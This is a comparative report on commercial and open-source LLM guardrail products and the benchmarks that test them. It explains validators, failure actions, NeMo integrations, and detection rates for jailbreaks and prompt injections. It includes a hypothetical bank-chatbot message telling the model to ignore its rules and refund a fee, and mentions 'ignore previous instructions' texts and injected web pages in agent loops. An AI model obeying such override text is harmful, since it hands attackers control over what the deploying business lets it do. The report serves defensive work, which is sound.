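# Guardrails AI and its competitors in the market for LLM guardrails

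## What Guardrails AI does and how the competing products differ

Guardrails AI is both a San Francisco company and the open-source Python framework it has published since 2023. The framework checks the text that an application sends to a large language model and the text that the model returns. A guardrail is software outside the model that inspects inputs or outputs while the application runs and can block or change them. Other guardrail products include NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard, Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety. Despite their confusingly similar names, the products are of several kinds, and some work better together than as replacements for one another.

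Developers put checks around a model because they cannot predict everything it will write. Shreya Rajpal, co-founder and chief executive, made this case for the company in Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024), noting that even the most advanced models produce factual errors and biases. The company's press release from the same day (Guardrails AI, 2024) gives plainer examples: a health insurance agent must never give medical advice, an attorney must never cite invented cases, and a support agent should not recommend a competitor. Human staff mostly follow such rules without being told, but a model's safety training will not cover all of them because many are specific to one business.

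Some users also try to make a model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. A prompt injection is text, from a user or a document, meant to replace the application's instructions with its own. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) calls moderation filters and jailbreak detectors the primary safeguard against misuse in deployed applications.

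When Meta's researchers introduced Llama Guard, they objected to reusing the tools that moderate posts on social networks, including Microsoft's. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue that none of these tools distinguished the risk in a user's question from the risk in a model's answer, that each enforced one fixed policy, that vendors offered them only as remote services, and that the models behind them were small. At least the second objection is out of date for Microsoft's service, which now lets customers train their own categories from examples.

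### Guards, validators and failure actions

Rajpal co-founded the company with Zayd Simjee, according to Harvey (2026), the legal AI company that now owns the business. She had previously worked on self-driving cars at Drive.ai and on autonomous systems at Apple. The framework appeared in 2023. On 15 February 2024 the company formally launched with $7.5 million in seed funding and opened Guardrails Hub, a registry from which developers installed ready-made checks until it closed in 2026. The Hub started with 50 checks, and the framework had more than 10,000 downloads a month at the time.

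Each check is a validator, which examines one text and returns pass or fail. A developer puts one or more validators into an object called a Guard and then calls the model through the Guard instead of directly. The Guard runs any input validators on the incoming messages, passes the messages to the model, and runs the output validators on the answer. When a text fails a check, the Guard takes the action the developer chose for that validator, so one Guard can raise an error over a leaked email address but only log a rude word.

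Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows the options using one example, in which a model's whole answer is "damn you!" and a validator flags toxic words.

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| reask | The Guard sends the model a new prompt containing the error message and asks for another answer |
| fix | The application receives "you!" |
| filter | The application receives an empty response |
| refrain | The application receives an empty response |
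| noop | The application receives the answer unchanged, and the log records the failure |
| exception | The program raises an error |
| fix_reask | The Guard fixes the text, checks it again, and asks the model again only if the fixed text also fails |

Filter and refrain look identical here because the sample is plain text. They differ on data with several fields, where filter drops only the field that fails and refrain withholds the whole output.

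An automatic fix suits some checks much better than others. In the sample, it produced "You!", which is hardly an answer. It works well for personal data. In Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, the fix replaces a name and an email address in a sentence with a placeholder tag for each. But a fix exists only where the validator's author has written one, and asking again requires another call to the model. Only noop and exception work with streaming, where an application shows the answer as the model produces it. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions as applications grow more complex, because the developer's own code can then decide how to handle each kind of failure.

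If the developer doesn't specify an action, the framework defaults to noop, which flags the result as having failed the check but doesn't block or change the message. For example, a message with a name and an email address goes through unchanged even if the validator detects both.

Validators also differ in how they check text. Some apply a rule. The `regex_match` validator compares text with a pattern of characters. With a pattern for American phone numbers, for example, it passes a ten-digit number grouped in the usual way and fails one with a digit in the wrong group. This check is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can only find what someone can describe as a pattern. Other validators run a model. The toxicity validator scores each sentence, and in the sample that Guardrails AI publishes with the package, it fails any sentence that crosses a threshold of 0.5. Developers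 can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the validator will then miss more insults. The same sample combines this validator in a Guard with one that looks for competitors' names. A rude remark about Apple's new iPhone fails both, and the error message lists both failures.

The framework's second function, which has less to do with safety, is to get a model's answers as data with named fields. Many applications need this so that another program can read the answer, but models tend to write prose by default. The developer describes the structure in a schema, using a Python library called Pydantic. The package's sample schema describes a pet, with one text field for the type of animal and another for its name. If the model supports function calling, an interface through which models return values for a program to use, the framework requests the data that way. Otherwise, it adds the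 schema to the prompt. If an answer has the wrong structure, the framework tries again at increasing intervals, up to 60 seconds apart.

A team that does not want the framework inside its program can run it as a separate server. The application then sends its model calls to that server in OpenAI's API format, and the server applies the Guard to them.

### The competing products

NeMo Guardrails is the competitor most similar to Guardrails AI. It is also an open-source Python package that runs checks around a model. NVIDIA's *Overview* calls these checks rails and attaches each to a stage of the conversation: user input, retrieved documents, dialogue, tool execution, or output. Guardrails AI has no real counterpart to the dialogue rails, which let a developer script the course of a conversation in Colang, a language NVIDIA made for the purpose. For example, a Colang flow might answer a question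 about overdrafts with the bank's approved wording and a question about politics with a polite refusal. A Guard in Guardrails AI checks the texts that pass through it and leaves the course of the conversation to the application.

NeMo Guardrails offers a choice of detection methods. To catch jailbreaks, it can ask the application's own language model whether an input is a jailbreak attempt, look for common patterns, or call a dedicated detector from NVIDIA or another vendor. Its options for personal data include validators from Guardrails AI. NVIDIA describes NeMo Guardrails as a way to orchestrate guardrails, and supplies its own Nemotron models for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection.

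Llama Guard is a safety classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe and names the category of harm. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download it. To make the first version, Inan and colleagues had Meta's in-house red team label 13,997 prompts and responses, then fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, on three quarters of them. Each request to the classifier contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a list of harm categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories on a second line. Developers can use the probability of that first word as a score and set a threshold that makes the classifier stricter or looser than its default.

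In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant tells them to steal one from a zoo. Llama Guard rates the question safe and the reply unsafe, under criminal planning. The same model checks both questions and replies, and only the wording of the instruction changes. Inan and colleagues wanted the model to classify content using only the categories listed in the request, so in some training examples they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This training lets a developer drop a category or describe a new one without retraining the model, although the model is less reliable on new categories than on those it was trained on.

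The current version is Llama Guard 4, which Meta released on 29 April 2025 and still listed in August 2026. It has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics processor and can judge both text and images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories, numbered S1 to S14, including violent crimes, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, elections and the abuse of code interpreters. The list does not include attacks on the model's instructions. NVIDIA's copy of the model card, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, warns that a prompt injection may get past Llama Guard itself and refers developers to a separate detector. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes that detector, a pair of models with 86 million and 22 million parameters. They label text as benign or malicious without using a list of categories, and process at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

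Lakera Guard is also a detector, but Lakera hosts the model. The application sends text to Lakera's service and gets a verdict back. Waibl and colleagues class Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4 as specialised guardrails, in contrast to general models such as GPT-5.4 that a developer prompts to act as the judge. LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, is an open-source library of scanners that runs in the developer's own environment. Each scanner looks for one kind of problem in a text. Despite their similar names, LLM Guard, Llama Guard and Lakera Guard come from three different companies.

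Amazon and Microsoft sell guardrails as metered cloud services, so the customer configures the checks and pays by use. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six types of policy:

- Content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, with an adjustable strength for each.
- Denied topics are subjects that the customer describes and the service then blocks.
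- Word filters block exact words or phrases, such as profanity or the names of competitors.
- Sensitive information filters block or mask personal data, including any pattern that the customer defines.
- Contextual grounding checks compare an answer with its source documents and with the user's question.
- Automated Reasoning checks test an answer against logical rules.

Customers can attach these policies to model calls on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The service's ApplyGuardrail function checks text without calling any model, so it also works for applications whose model runs elsewhere.

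Azure AI Content Safety rates the severity of harmful content, whereas Llama Guard only classifies it. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines four harms (hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and the service scores each text from 0 to 7 on each. "I hate cats" scores 0 for hate and "I hate you" scores 2. On request, the service merges neighbouring levels and returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6, which is the only scale available for images. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, grades the same harms as safe, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses the grade at which blocking starts. A threshold of "low" blocks the most, since it catches low severity and everything above. Microsoft labels it the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, which appears to be a mistake and could lead readers to configure the filter backwards.

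Microsoft sells further checks around this core and now markets the set as Foundry Safety. Prompt Shields checks for attacks in a user's message or in third-party documents. Groundedness detection compares answers with source material, and protected material detection finds known lyrics, articles and code. A task adherence check for agents (models that act through tools) looks for tool calls that depart from what the user wanted.

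### One message to a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that can look up accounts and refund fees. A customer gives an account number, tells the chatbot to ignore its rules, and asks it to refund an overdraft fee. The account number is sensitive, but the chatbot may need it to find the account. The instruction to ignore the rules is a prompt injection as defined above, although vendors classify such messages differently. Microsoft, for example, classifies a user's direct attempt as a jailbreak.

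With Guardrails AI, the bank would set a personal-data validator on incoming messages. The published sample catches names and email addresses, but it may not catch this bank's account numbers, because each bank has its own format. The developer would probably have to supply a pattern. The ready-made `regex_match` validator passes text that matches its pattern, but the bank needs matching text to fail, so someone would have to negate the pattern or write a new validator. Detecting the attack requires a second validator that uses a detection model. Depending on the action set, the application gets back an error to handle or a message with the number masked. If nobody set an action, it gets back the original message.

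NeMo Guardrails would run comparable checks as input rails and return a finished reply in the same format as any answer from the model. It can also use an execution rail to examine the refund when the model tries to call the tool, which matters if the attack has got past every check on the text. The bank would still have to write the flow and the rule for refunds.

Llama Guard 4 would most likely classify the message as "safe". Its privacy category covers responses that expose someone's private information, and the customer has only typed in their own account number. Its list of hazards doesn't include requests to ignore the rules either. Prompt Guard 2 is better at detecting those. In Meta's own example, it gives a score of 1.000 to a text that starts by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and 0.001 to "Hello, world!". Neither model masks the account number or writes a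 reply. Llama Guard 4's default list can also cause problems for a bank, because category S6 covers specialised financial advice. The model could flag a chatbot's ordinary answers about mortgages until the developer rewrites or removes that category.

Lakera Guard would check the message for an attack, much as Prompt Guard does, but it would run remotely and return a result for the application to act on. With LLM Guard, the developer would choose one scanner for personal data and another for prompt injection, and run both on the message.

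Bedrock Guardrails has a filter for each half. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists jailbreaks and prompt injections under the prompt attack category, and the sensitive information filter accepts a custom pattern for the account number. If the service blocks the message, the customer sees a reply that the bank wrote in advance. If it only masks the number, the rest of the message goes on to the model. AWS warns that if the bank has turned on logging of model calls, blocked content appears in those logs as plain text. The logs can therefore contain account numbers that the filter kept from the model.

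Azure AI Content Safety would presumably score the message 0 for all four harms. Prompt Shields should flag the instruction. Microsoft's product page doesn't list a check for personal data, so the bank would have to plan on finding the account number another way.

Whichever product the bank buys, the developer still has several jobs to do. The developer must decide whether the chatbot may see the account number and, if not, how the application will find the account once a filter has masked the number. The developer must also verify that the customer owns the account, and should put the refund policy in the banking system, where the wording of a message can't change it. The Automated Reasoning checks come closest to taking over some of this work, but they test the chatbot's answers against rules that the bank must write first.

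### Frameworks, detectors and services

The products differ in which parts of a guardrail they supply. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails are frameworks that run detectors at the right moment and act on the results. Llama Guard and Lakera Guard are detectors, which return a verdict and leave the action to other software. Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety combine detectors with the software that applies them and charge for the whole package. LLM Guard falls between the first two groups because it includes both detectors and the code to run them.

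The products are therefore partly complements. A bank could call Llama Guard from a Guardrails AI validator, but it would seldom want both Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails for the same job. Frameworks compete mainly with other frameworks, and detectors with other detectors, while a system that a team assembles from these parts competes with ready-made cloud services. A framework's accuracy depends entirely on the detectors it runs, so any figure for how well Guardrails AI catches jailbreaks or personal data measures the particular validator used in the test.

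## How the products connect, according to their documentation

Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails are competing frameworks, but NVIDIA documents a way to run Guardrails AI's validators inside NeMo Guardrails, though some of the instructions are out of date. Such documentation is good evidence that a connection exists and of how developers set it up, but poor evidence of how many people use it or how well it works.

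### Guardrails AI validators inside NeMo Guardrails

The integration first appears in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.16.0, from September 2025. Zayd Simjee argued for it later that month in a post for Guardrails AI (2025), saying that Guardrails AI's checks on individual texts complement NeMo's scripted conversations. That is fair, but NeMo Guardrails also has many input and output checks of its own.

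Simjee also wrote that a guardrails package can make a model's responses up to 20 times more accurate than its raw output. The post includes no test, dataset or definition of accuracy to support the figure. The claim is about guardrails packages in general, so even if true, it would not show that combining these two products helps.

Developers can refer by name to ten validators that NVIDIA has registered in advance. Nine are Guardrails AI's own, and the tenth, `restricttotopic`, comes from the company Tryolabs.

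| Type of check | Validators |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | `toxic_language`, `detect_jailbreak`, `guardrails_pii` (personal data) |
| Subject matter | `competitor_check`, `restricttotopic` |
| Support from source texts | `provenance_llm` |
| Format | `one_line`, `regex_match`, `valid_json`, `valid_length` |

The developer sets them up in config.yml, the file that holds the settings of a NeMo Guardrails application. In NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration*, this takes two steps. The developer first declares each validator with its parameters, then attaches it to the input or output. A short configuration for a bank's chatbot might look like this:

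```yaml
rails:
  config:
    guardrails_ai:
      validators:
        - name: guardrails_pii
          parameters:
            entities: ["email", "phone_number"]
        - name: toxic_language
          parameters:
            threshold: 0.5
            validation_method: "sentence"
  input:     # before the model receives the message
    flows:
      - guardrailsai check input $validator="guardrails_pii"
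  output:    # before the customer receives the answer
    flows:
      - guardrailsai check output $validator="toxic_language"
```

Suppose a customer asks why the bank charged an overdraft fee and adds an email address for the reply. NeMo Guardrails starts the input flow, which calls the action `validate_guardrails_ai_input`. An action is a Python function that a flow can run. This action runs a Guard containing the personal-data validator on the message, and the validator detects the email address and returns a failure. The action then passes the flow a result with two fields: `validation_result`, which holds the raw validation output from Guardrails AI, and `valid`, which is true or false. Here `valid` is false, so the flow blocks the message before it reaches the main model, and the customer gets a refusal.

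If the customer asks again without the address, the message passes and the model writes an answer. The output flow then calls `validate_guardrails_ai_output`, which runs the toxicity validator on each sentence. Every sentence in a polite answer should score below the threshold of 0.5, so the customer sees the answer. If even one sentence scored above the threshold, the customer would see the refusal again.

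The bank might well dislike the first result, since the customer only gave an email address. Used alone, Guardrails AI can replace the address with a placeholder and let the message continue. NeMo's built-in Guardrails AI flows can only allow or block a message. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* marks every flow that rewrites text, and these flows have no such mark. To mask the address, the bank would need a different rail or an action of its own. The integration therefore gives NeMo users Guardrails AI's detectors but not its range of failure actions.

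NVIDIA's first instructions did not mention the `valid` field, and flows that relied on it did not work properly until version 0.21.0. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), a copy of the project's release notes, dates that version to 12 March 2026, six months after the integration appeared. On older versions, a failed check may not block the message, so this is worth testing.

NVIDIA changed the format of results again in version 0.24.0, according to its *Release Notes*. *Rail Outcomes* requires the action behind a built-in rail to return an object that records the decision as allow, block or transform. The flow then tests the object's `is_blocked` property. The integration page still described `valid` on 24 October 2026, so a developer writing a custom flow needs to check which format the installed version returns.

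The installation instructions were also out of date by then. In June 2026 NVIDIA told developers to download validators with `guardrails hub install`, and it still did on 24 October. However, Guardrails AI had set 6 August as the final cutoff for the command and the registry behind it, and now publishes validators on PyPI. NVIDIA also says that NeMo Guardrails will look up any other validator on the Hub, which presumably fails now that the registry has closed. The install command in Simjee's example also skips the local detection model, which probably leaves the validator dependent on Guardrails AI's hosted models, and the company scheduled those servers to shut down on 6 August too. These problems are small to fix, but they suggest that NVIDIA was not maintaining the integration closely.

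Installing NeMo Guardrails doesn't install Guardrails AI. With NeMo's default settings, a developer may not notice that the package is missing until the first message that needs it. To find out at startup, the developer can require IORails, the newer of NeMo's two engines, which won't run a rail that needs the package unless it is installed.

### The delay that checks add

NeMo Guardrails caches validators after their first use and reuses a Guard when a later call has the same validator and parameters. This avoids setting up the check again, but each new message still needs its own check.

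When checks run one after another, their delays add up, so three input checks of 100 milliseconds each would delay the model by 300 milliseconds. Developers can run rails in parallel instead, which brings the delay closer to that of the slowest check. NVIDIA reports about half a second of added delay for five guardrails running in parallel on graphics processors. Guardrails AI's validators may run on slower hardware or call another language model, so that figure is not a guide to their delay.

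IORails can also hide the delay by starting the main model while the input checks are still running and holding back the answer until they finish. This doesn't suit the bank's personal-data check, because the model would already have received the email address by the time the flow blocked the message. NVIDIA disables the feature when a rail rewrites the user's message, because the model would otherwise read the original text. The Guardrails AI flow doesn't rewrite messages, so it doesn't trigger this protection.

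### LangChain and LlamaIndex

LangChain is a general framework for building applications as chains, in which each step passes its output to the next. In Guardrails AI's 2024 and 2025 releases, the `to_runnable` method turns a Guard into one of these steps. Developers place it after the model so that the validators check the answer before any later step uses it. Older examples usually import validators from `guardrails.hub`, which Guardrails AI has deprecated in favour of `guardrails_ai`, so their imports need updating.

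NeMo's counterpart is RunnableRails, which developers can use to wrap a model or a whole chain in rails. NVIDIA also documents how to register a chain as an action for a rail to call, which suits a team that has already written a check in LangChain. NVIDIA rewrote RunnableRails in October 2025 to support streaming and batches of requests.

In May 2026, NVIDIA made LangChain an optional part of NeMo Guardrails, after many customers had asked it to depend less on the framework. Developers who want to use LangChain now have to set `NEMOGUARDRAILS_LLM_FRAMEWORK` to `langchain` and install the matching LangChain packages. A tutorial written before May may therefore fail on a fresh installation.

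Chains suit applications with a fixed sequence of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each call may contain new text from a tool, such as a web page with a prompt injection in it. A guardrail wrapped around the whole agent checks only the user's request and the final answer. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, offers a better place for checks in its middleware, which is code that runs at set points in the agent's loop, including before and after each model call. LangChain also supplies its own middleware for personal data, which overlaps with Guardrails AI's validator.

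NVIDIA added a GuardrailsMiddleware class in March 2026, according to GitPedia, so NeMo's rails can run at these points too. For a new agent, this looks like a better choice than RunnableRails. In principle, a LangChain agent could also use a Guardrails AI validator this way, by running NeMo Guardrails with the validator inside it. But the team would have to keep three frameworks compatible to run that one check.

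LlamaIndex is a framework for applications that answer questions from a collection of documents. It retrieves relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A developer can check the passages for personal data or hidden instructions before the model reads them, then check the answer for toxic language or claims that the passages don't support. A Guard can do both, since it can validate any text. Guardrails AI has also published classes that put a Guard around LlamaIndex's query and chat engines. These are convenient for checking questions and answers, but the engine handles the passages internally, so checking them requires a separate call to a Guard.

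NeMo Guardrails has built-in flows for checking retrieved text, but none of them uses Guardrails AI, so it is less helpful to someone who wants Guardrails AI to do the checking. NVIDIA's support for LlamaIndex is unclear. Its product page names LlamaIndex as a supported framework, but its online documentation, as of 24 November 2026, lists only LangChain and LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agents, under framework integrations. A LlamaIndex developer would probably have to call NeMo Guardrails through its Python interface or its server.

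### The other detectors in NeMo's catalogue

On 28 November 2026, NeMo Guardrails had 36 built-in rails, including Guardrails AI and Llama Guard. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the developer hosts Llama Guard, adds its address to config.yml, and lists `llama guard check input` and `llama guard check output` among the flows. The developer can edit the harm categories in a separate file. NVIDIA shows the chatbot answering a question about how to use the company's software and refusing one about using it to plan a theft. These two examples can confirm that the parts are connected, but they don't measure the classifier's accuracy. The tutorial uses the original Llama Guard, so a developer who wants Llama Guard 4 would have to update the categories.

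Most of the outside suppliers are commercial. NVIDIA's *Third-Party APIs* covers services from ActiveFence, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Fiddler and Trend Micro, among others, and version 0.24.0 added one from F5. Developers connect these services to an application in much the same way as they connect Guardrails AI, by supplying an access key or other settings and adding the name of a flow.

This arrangement gives Guardrails AI wider distribution, because NeMo users can add its validators without rebuilding their applications around a Guard. They can also remove them almost as easily. For personal data alone, NVIDIA lists five alternatives: its own GLiNER model, Microsoft's Presidio, Private AI, Polygraf and AutoAlign. Switching to one of them mostly means changing a few lines in config.yml, and several can mask the data instead of blocking the whole message. NeMo Guardrails also has rails for jailbreaks,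 unsafe content, off-topic questions and text patterns. The catalogue has fewer obvious substitutes for Guardrails AI's checks on JSON and answer length, but those checks are among the easiest for a developer to write.

NVIDIA added Pangea AI Guard to the catalogue in the same release as Guardrails AI. It has since deprecated the Pangea integration, plans to remove it, and directs users to CrowdStrike's service instead.

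Guardrails AI's framework can also run other companies' models. For example, PyPI lists a Guardrails AI validator built on ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier. Guardrails AI can therefore be either the host or a supplier, depending on the application.

NeMo's catalogue has no built-in rail for Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Azure AI Content Safety. The Guardrails AI and NVIDIA documents cited above also don't describe a link between Guardrails AI and Bedrock, Azure or Lakera. A developer could still build one, for example by writing a custom validator that sends text to Amazon's ApplyGuardrail function and converts the reply into a pass or a fail. The team would then have to pay for Amazon's checks and maintain the connecting code, which makes little sense unless the application already relies on Guardrails AI for something else.

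## What comparative tests of the products found

Four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover most of these products, but none settles how Guardrails AI ranks against its competitors. Two come from vendors whose own products did well. The consultancy Wavestone ran the third but did not say which Guardrails AI validator it used. The fourth, BELLS-O, is the most careful but does not include Guardrails AI.

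### Tests by companies that sell guardrails

Guardrails AI launched its benchmark on 12 February 2025. Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) describes it as a guide for teams choosing a guardrail, covering more than 20 products in six categories. On the home page of Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, a Guardrails AI validator is the best model in all six. The scores are F1 scores:

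| Category | Best validator's score |
|---|---|
| Restricting the topic | 0.93 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.81 |
| Hallucination | 0.77 |
| Toxic language | 0.72 |
| Competitors' names | 0.67 |
| Personal data | 0.65 |

Guardrails AI reports tiny leads for some of its validators. On jailbreaks, it gives its Detect Jailbreak validator a score of 0.8118, compared with 0.8101 for Claude 3 Haiku, a general model from Anthropic, and 0.67 for Meta's Prompt Guard. On hallucination, it gives its ProvenanceLLM validator 0.77, compared with 0.75 for Bespoke Labs' Minicheck and 0.65 for Microsoft's groundedness detection. The page lists only 693 samples across seven types of error, so a gap of 0.015 could easily be chance.

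The scoring may also favour products with an adjustable threshold. Guardrails AI refers to a "Max F1 score" in its commentary on the jailbreak results, which usually means the best F1 that any threshold produces on the test data. A customer has to choose the threshold before knowing which prompts are attacks, so real results would tend to be lower. Guardrails AI also acknowledges in the commentary that Anthropic's model catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

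The delays in the Index are almost certainly in seconds, though the tables label them as milliseconds. The hallucination table gives 4.2651 "ms" for ProvenanceLLM, which has to call a language model, and the jailbreak table gives 1.8267 "ms" for Claude 3 Haiku. A request to a remote model takes far longer than that. The chart on the home page measures delay in seconds, on a scale from 0 to 0.072, and Detect Jailbreak's figure of 0.0527 fits that scale. Read as seconds, the delays are plausible, at about 53 milliseconds for Detect Jailbreak, 1.8 seconds for Claude 3 Haiku and 4.3 seconds for ProvenanceLLM. Minicheck takes 0.7 seconds and scores almost as well as ProvenanceLLM, so it looks like the better choice for a chatbot.

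Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* says the company has published the dataset and code, which lets outsiders check the results. Waibl and colleagues, who cite the Index, complain that existing benchmarks are often biased towards vendors, omit cost and delay, and rarely include general models. The first complaint fits the Index well, but the others fit less well because the Index reports delays and includes Claude 3 Haiku, a general model. Guardrails AI does not appear to have replied.

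Two months later, Enkrypt AI, which also sells guardrails, published its own test in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that stronger protection always makes a product slower or less usable. The researchers ran each product on five sets of prompts that it should mostly let through and five sets of attacks. The table shows F1 scores on two sets of each kind, with the average delay on the attack sets.

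| Product | PHTest (harmless, looks risky) | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts (harmless) | SAGE (attacks) | WildJailbreak (attacks) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | 0.917 | 0.777 | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.35 s |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.20 s |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.978 | 0.917 | 0.69 s |
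| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.897 | 0.636 | 0.96 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |

These F1 scores look better than the underlying results. If a set contains only attacks, every flag is correct, so precision is always 1 and F1 exceeds the share of attacks caught. If SAGE is such a set, Guardrails AI's 0.600 means it caught about 43% of the attacks, and Azure's 0.010 means it caught about 0.5%. The same arithmetic applies to sets of only harmless prompts, so Bedrock's 0.112 on the Awesome ChatGPT Prompts would mean it let through only about 6% of them. Many of those prompts ask a model to play a role, which may have triggered Bedrock's filter.

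Guardrails AI did worse than Bedrock on all five attack sets and was slower. It scored 0.620 and Azure scored 0.811 on a set built from Guardrails AI's own jailbreak data, from which Kuamr and colleagues had removed the plainly harmful prompts. This suggests that Guardrails AI raises many false alarms on prompts that merely resemble attacks. But Kuamr and colleagues don't name the validator they used, and the tests date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the validators available now perform.

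Enkrypt AI's staff also created SAGE and two of the other four attack sets, including a set of long prompts on which Enkrypt's product scored a perfect 1.000. But the paper reports that NeMo Guardrails beat Enkrypt's product on both SAGE and WildJailbreak.

Other vendors' benchmarks also favor the vendor's own product. Fiddler AI's *2025 benchmarks report* (2025) ranks Fiddler's guardrail as the fastest, cheapest and most secure, and places Bedrock and Azure in the "middle of the pack". A vendor can get such a result without falsifying anything, because it knows its own product's best settings, may test competitors on their defaults, and tends to collect the kinds of attack it has already built its product to catch.

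### Wavestone's test on default settings

In November 2025 the consultancy Wavestone published *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, a comparison of nine products. Wavestone had no guardrail of its own in the test, but the article doesn't discuss any business ties to the cloud providers that did best. Wavestone tested every product with default settings on a public dataset of about two-thirds legitimate and one-third malicious prompts, some of them deliberately ambiguous.

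The cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had F1 scores above 80%. Microsoft's Azure never flagged a legitimate prompt, and Amazon's Bedrock caught more malicious prompts than the other two. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard flagged none.

Flagging everything produces a surprisingly respectable F1. Suppose there are 300 prompts, of which 100 are malicious. A guardrail that flags all 300 catches every malicious prompt, so its recall is 1. Only 100 of its 300 flags are right, so its precision is 1/3. The harmonic mean of the two is:

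F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

But the guardrail is useless because it also blocked all 200 harmless prompts. A guardrail that flags nothing conventionally gets an F1 of 0, even though it classifies 200 of the 300 prompts correctly.

F1 also depends heavily on the share of prompts that are malicious. On the 300 prompts above, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages would make 90 correct flags and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.9. If a bank's chatbot received 10,000 messages, of which 100 were attacks, the same detector would make 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, and its F1 would drop to 0.26. The false-positive rate is more useful to a bank because it shows how often the guardrail will turn away ordinary customers.

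Guardrails AI blocked everything in Wavestone's test, but that doesn't mean it always does. The framework has no default detector, so someone must have chosen a validator, and the article doesn't name it. An unsuitable validator could easily produce this result, as `valid_json` would by failing any message written in ordinary prose. A mistake in the code that connected the products could also produce it.

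The results for NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard may not hold generally either. Kumar and colleagues ran NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini, and it let most harmless prompts through. Wavestone's pipeline used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. If NeMo Guardrails used that model to judge the prompts, the model may explain the result. In a test by NVIDIA, the share of policy violations detected rose from 75% to about 99% as NVIDIA added safeguard models to NeMo Guardrails. LLM Guard doesn't let everything through, since BELLS-O found that it flagged about half of the harmless prompts in the BELLS-O jailbreak sets.

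Wavestone's results for the cloud services are more informative because those services have built-in detectors. In a second test, Wavestone attacked all three services with Promptfoo, a tool that generates attack prompts automatically, and each blocked between 95% and 97% of the prompts. Raising the sensitivity of Bedrock or Google's Model Armor blocked more attacks but also more harmless prompts.

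### BELLS-O, the most independent test

Waibl and colleagues published BELLS-O in June 2026 and revised it in November. They worked in a research programme with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, and they declare no competing interests. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, but not Guardrails AI, NeMo Guardrails or Bedrock Guardrails. They did test NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model, which NeMo Guardrails can run. The model caught 87.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones.

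The content moderation data consisted of 1,400 user prompts and 1,300 model answers, with 300 harmless items in each set. Most systems classified each item five times. The jailbreak sets had about 19,000 prompts, but each system ran on them only once. A separate prompt injection test used 2,228 prompts. The table gives the results for the products covered here.

| Product and task | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Delay | Cost per 1,000 texts |
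|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, user prompts | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| Llama Guard 4, model answers | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 s | $0.10 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, user prompts | 52.9% | 1.7% | not measured | not measured |
| Lakera Guard, user prompts | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| Lakera Guard, model answers | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| Lakera Guard, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
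| Lakera Guard, prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| LLM Guard, jailbreaks | 63% | 50% | 0.02 s | $0.01 |
| LLM Guard, prompt injections | 63% | under 1% | 0.02 s | $0.01 |

The testers ran LLM Guard themselves on a rented GPU, so its measured latency, unlike that of Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4, does not include network time.

Azure's detection rate was low mostly because Waibl and colleagues tested 11 categories of harm, while the Azure function they called scores only four. Within those four, it caught 93% of sexual content, 90% of hate speech, 90% of self-harm prompts and 74% of prompts about physical harm. Outside them, it caught only 7% of prompts about cyberattacks and 13% of those that threatened someone's privacy. These figures are rough because they come from a single run, but the gap between the two groups is large. The check might be adequate for a social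 app but would be of little use to a bank that mainly worries about fraud.

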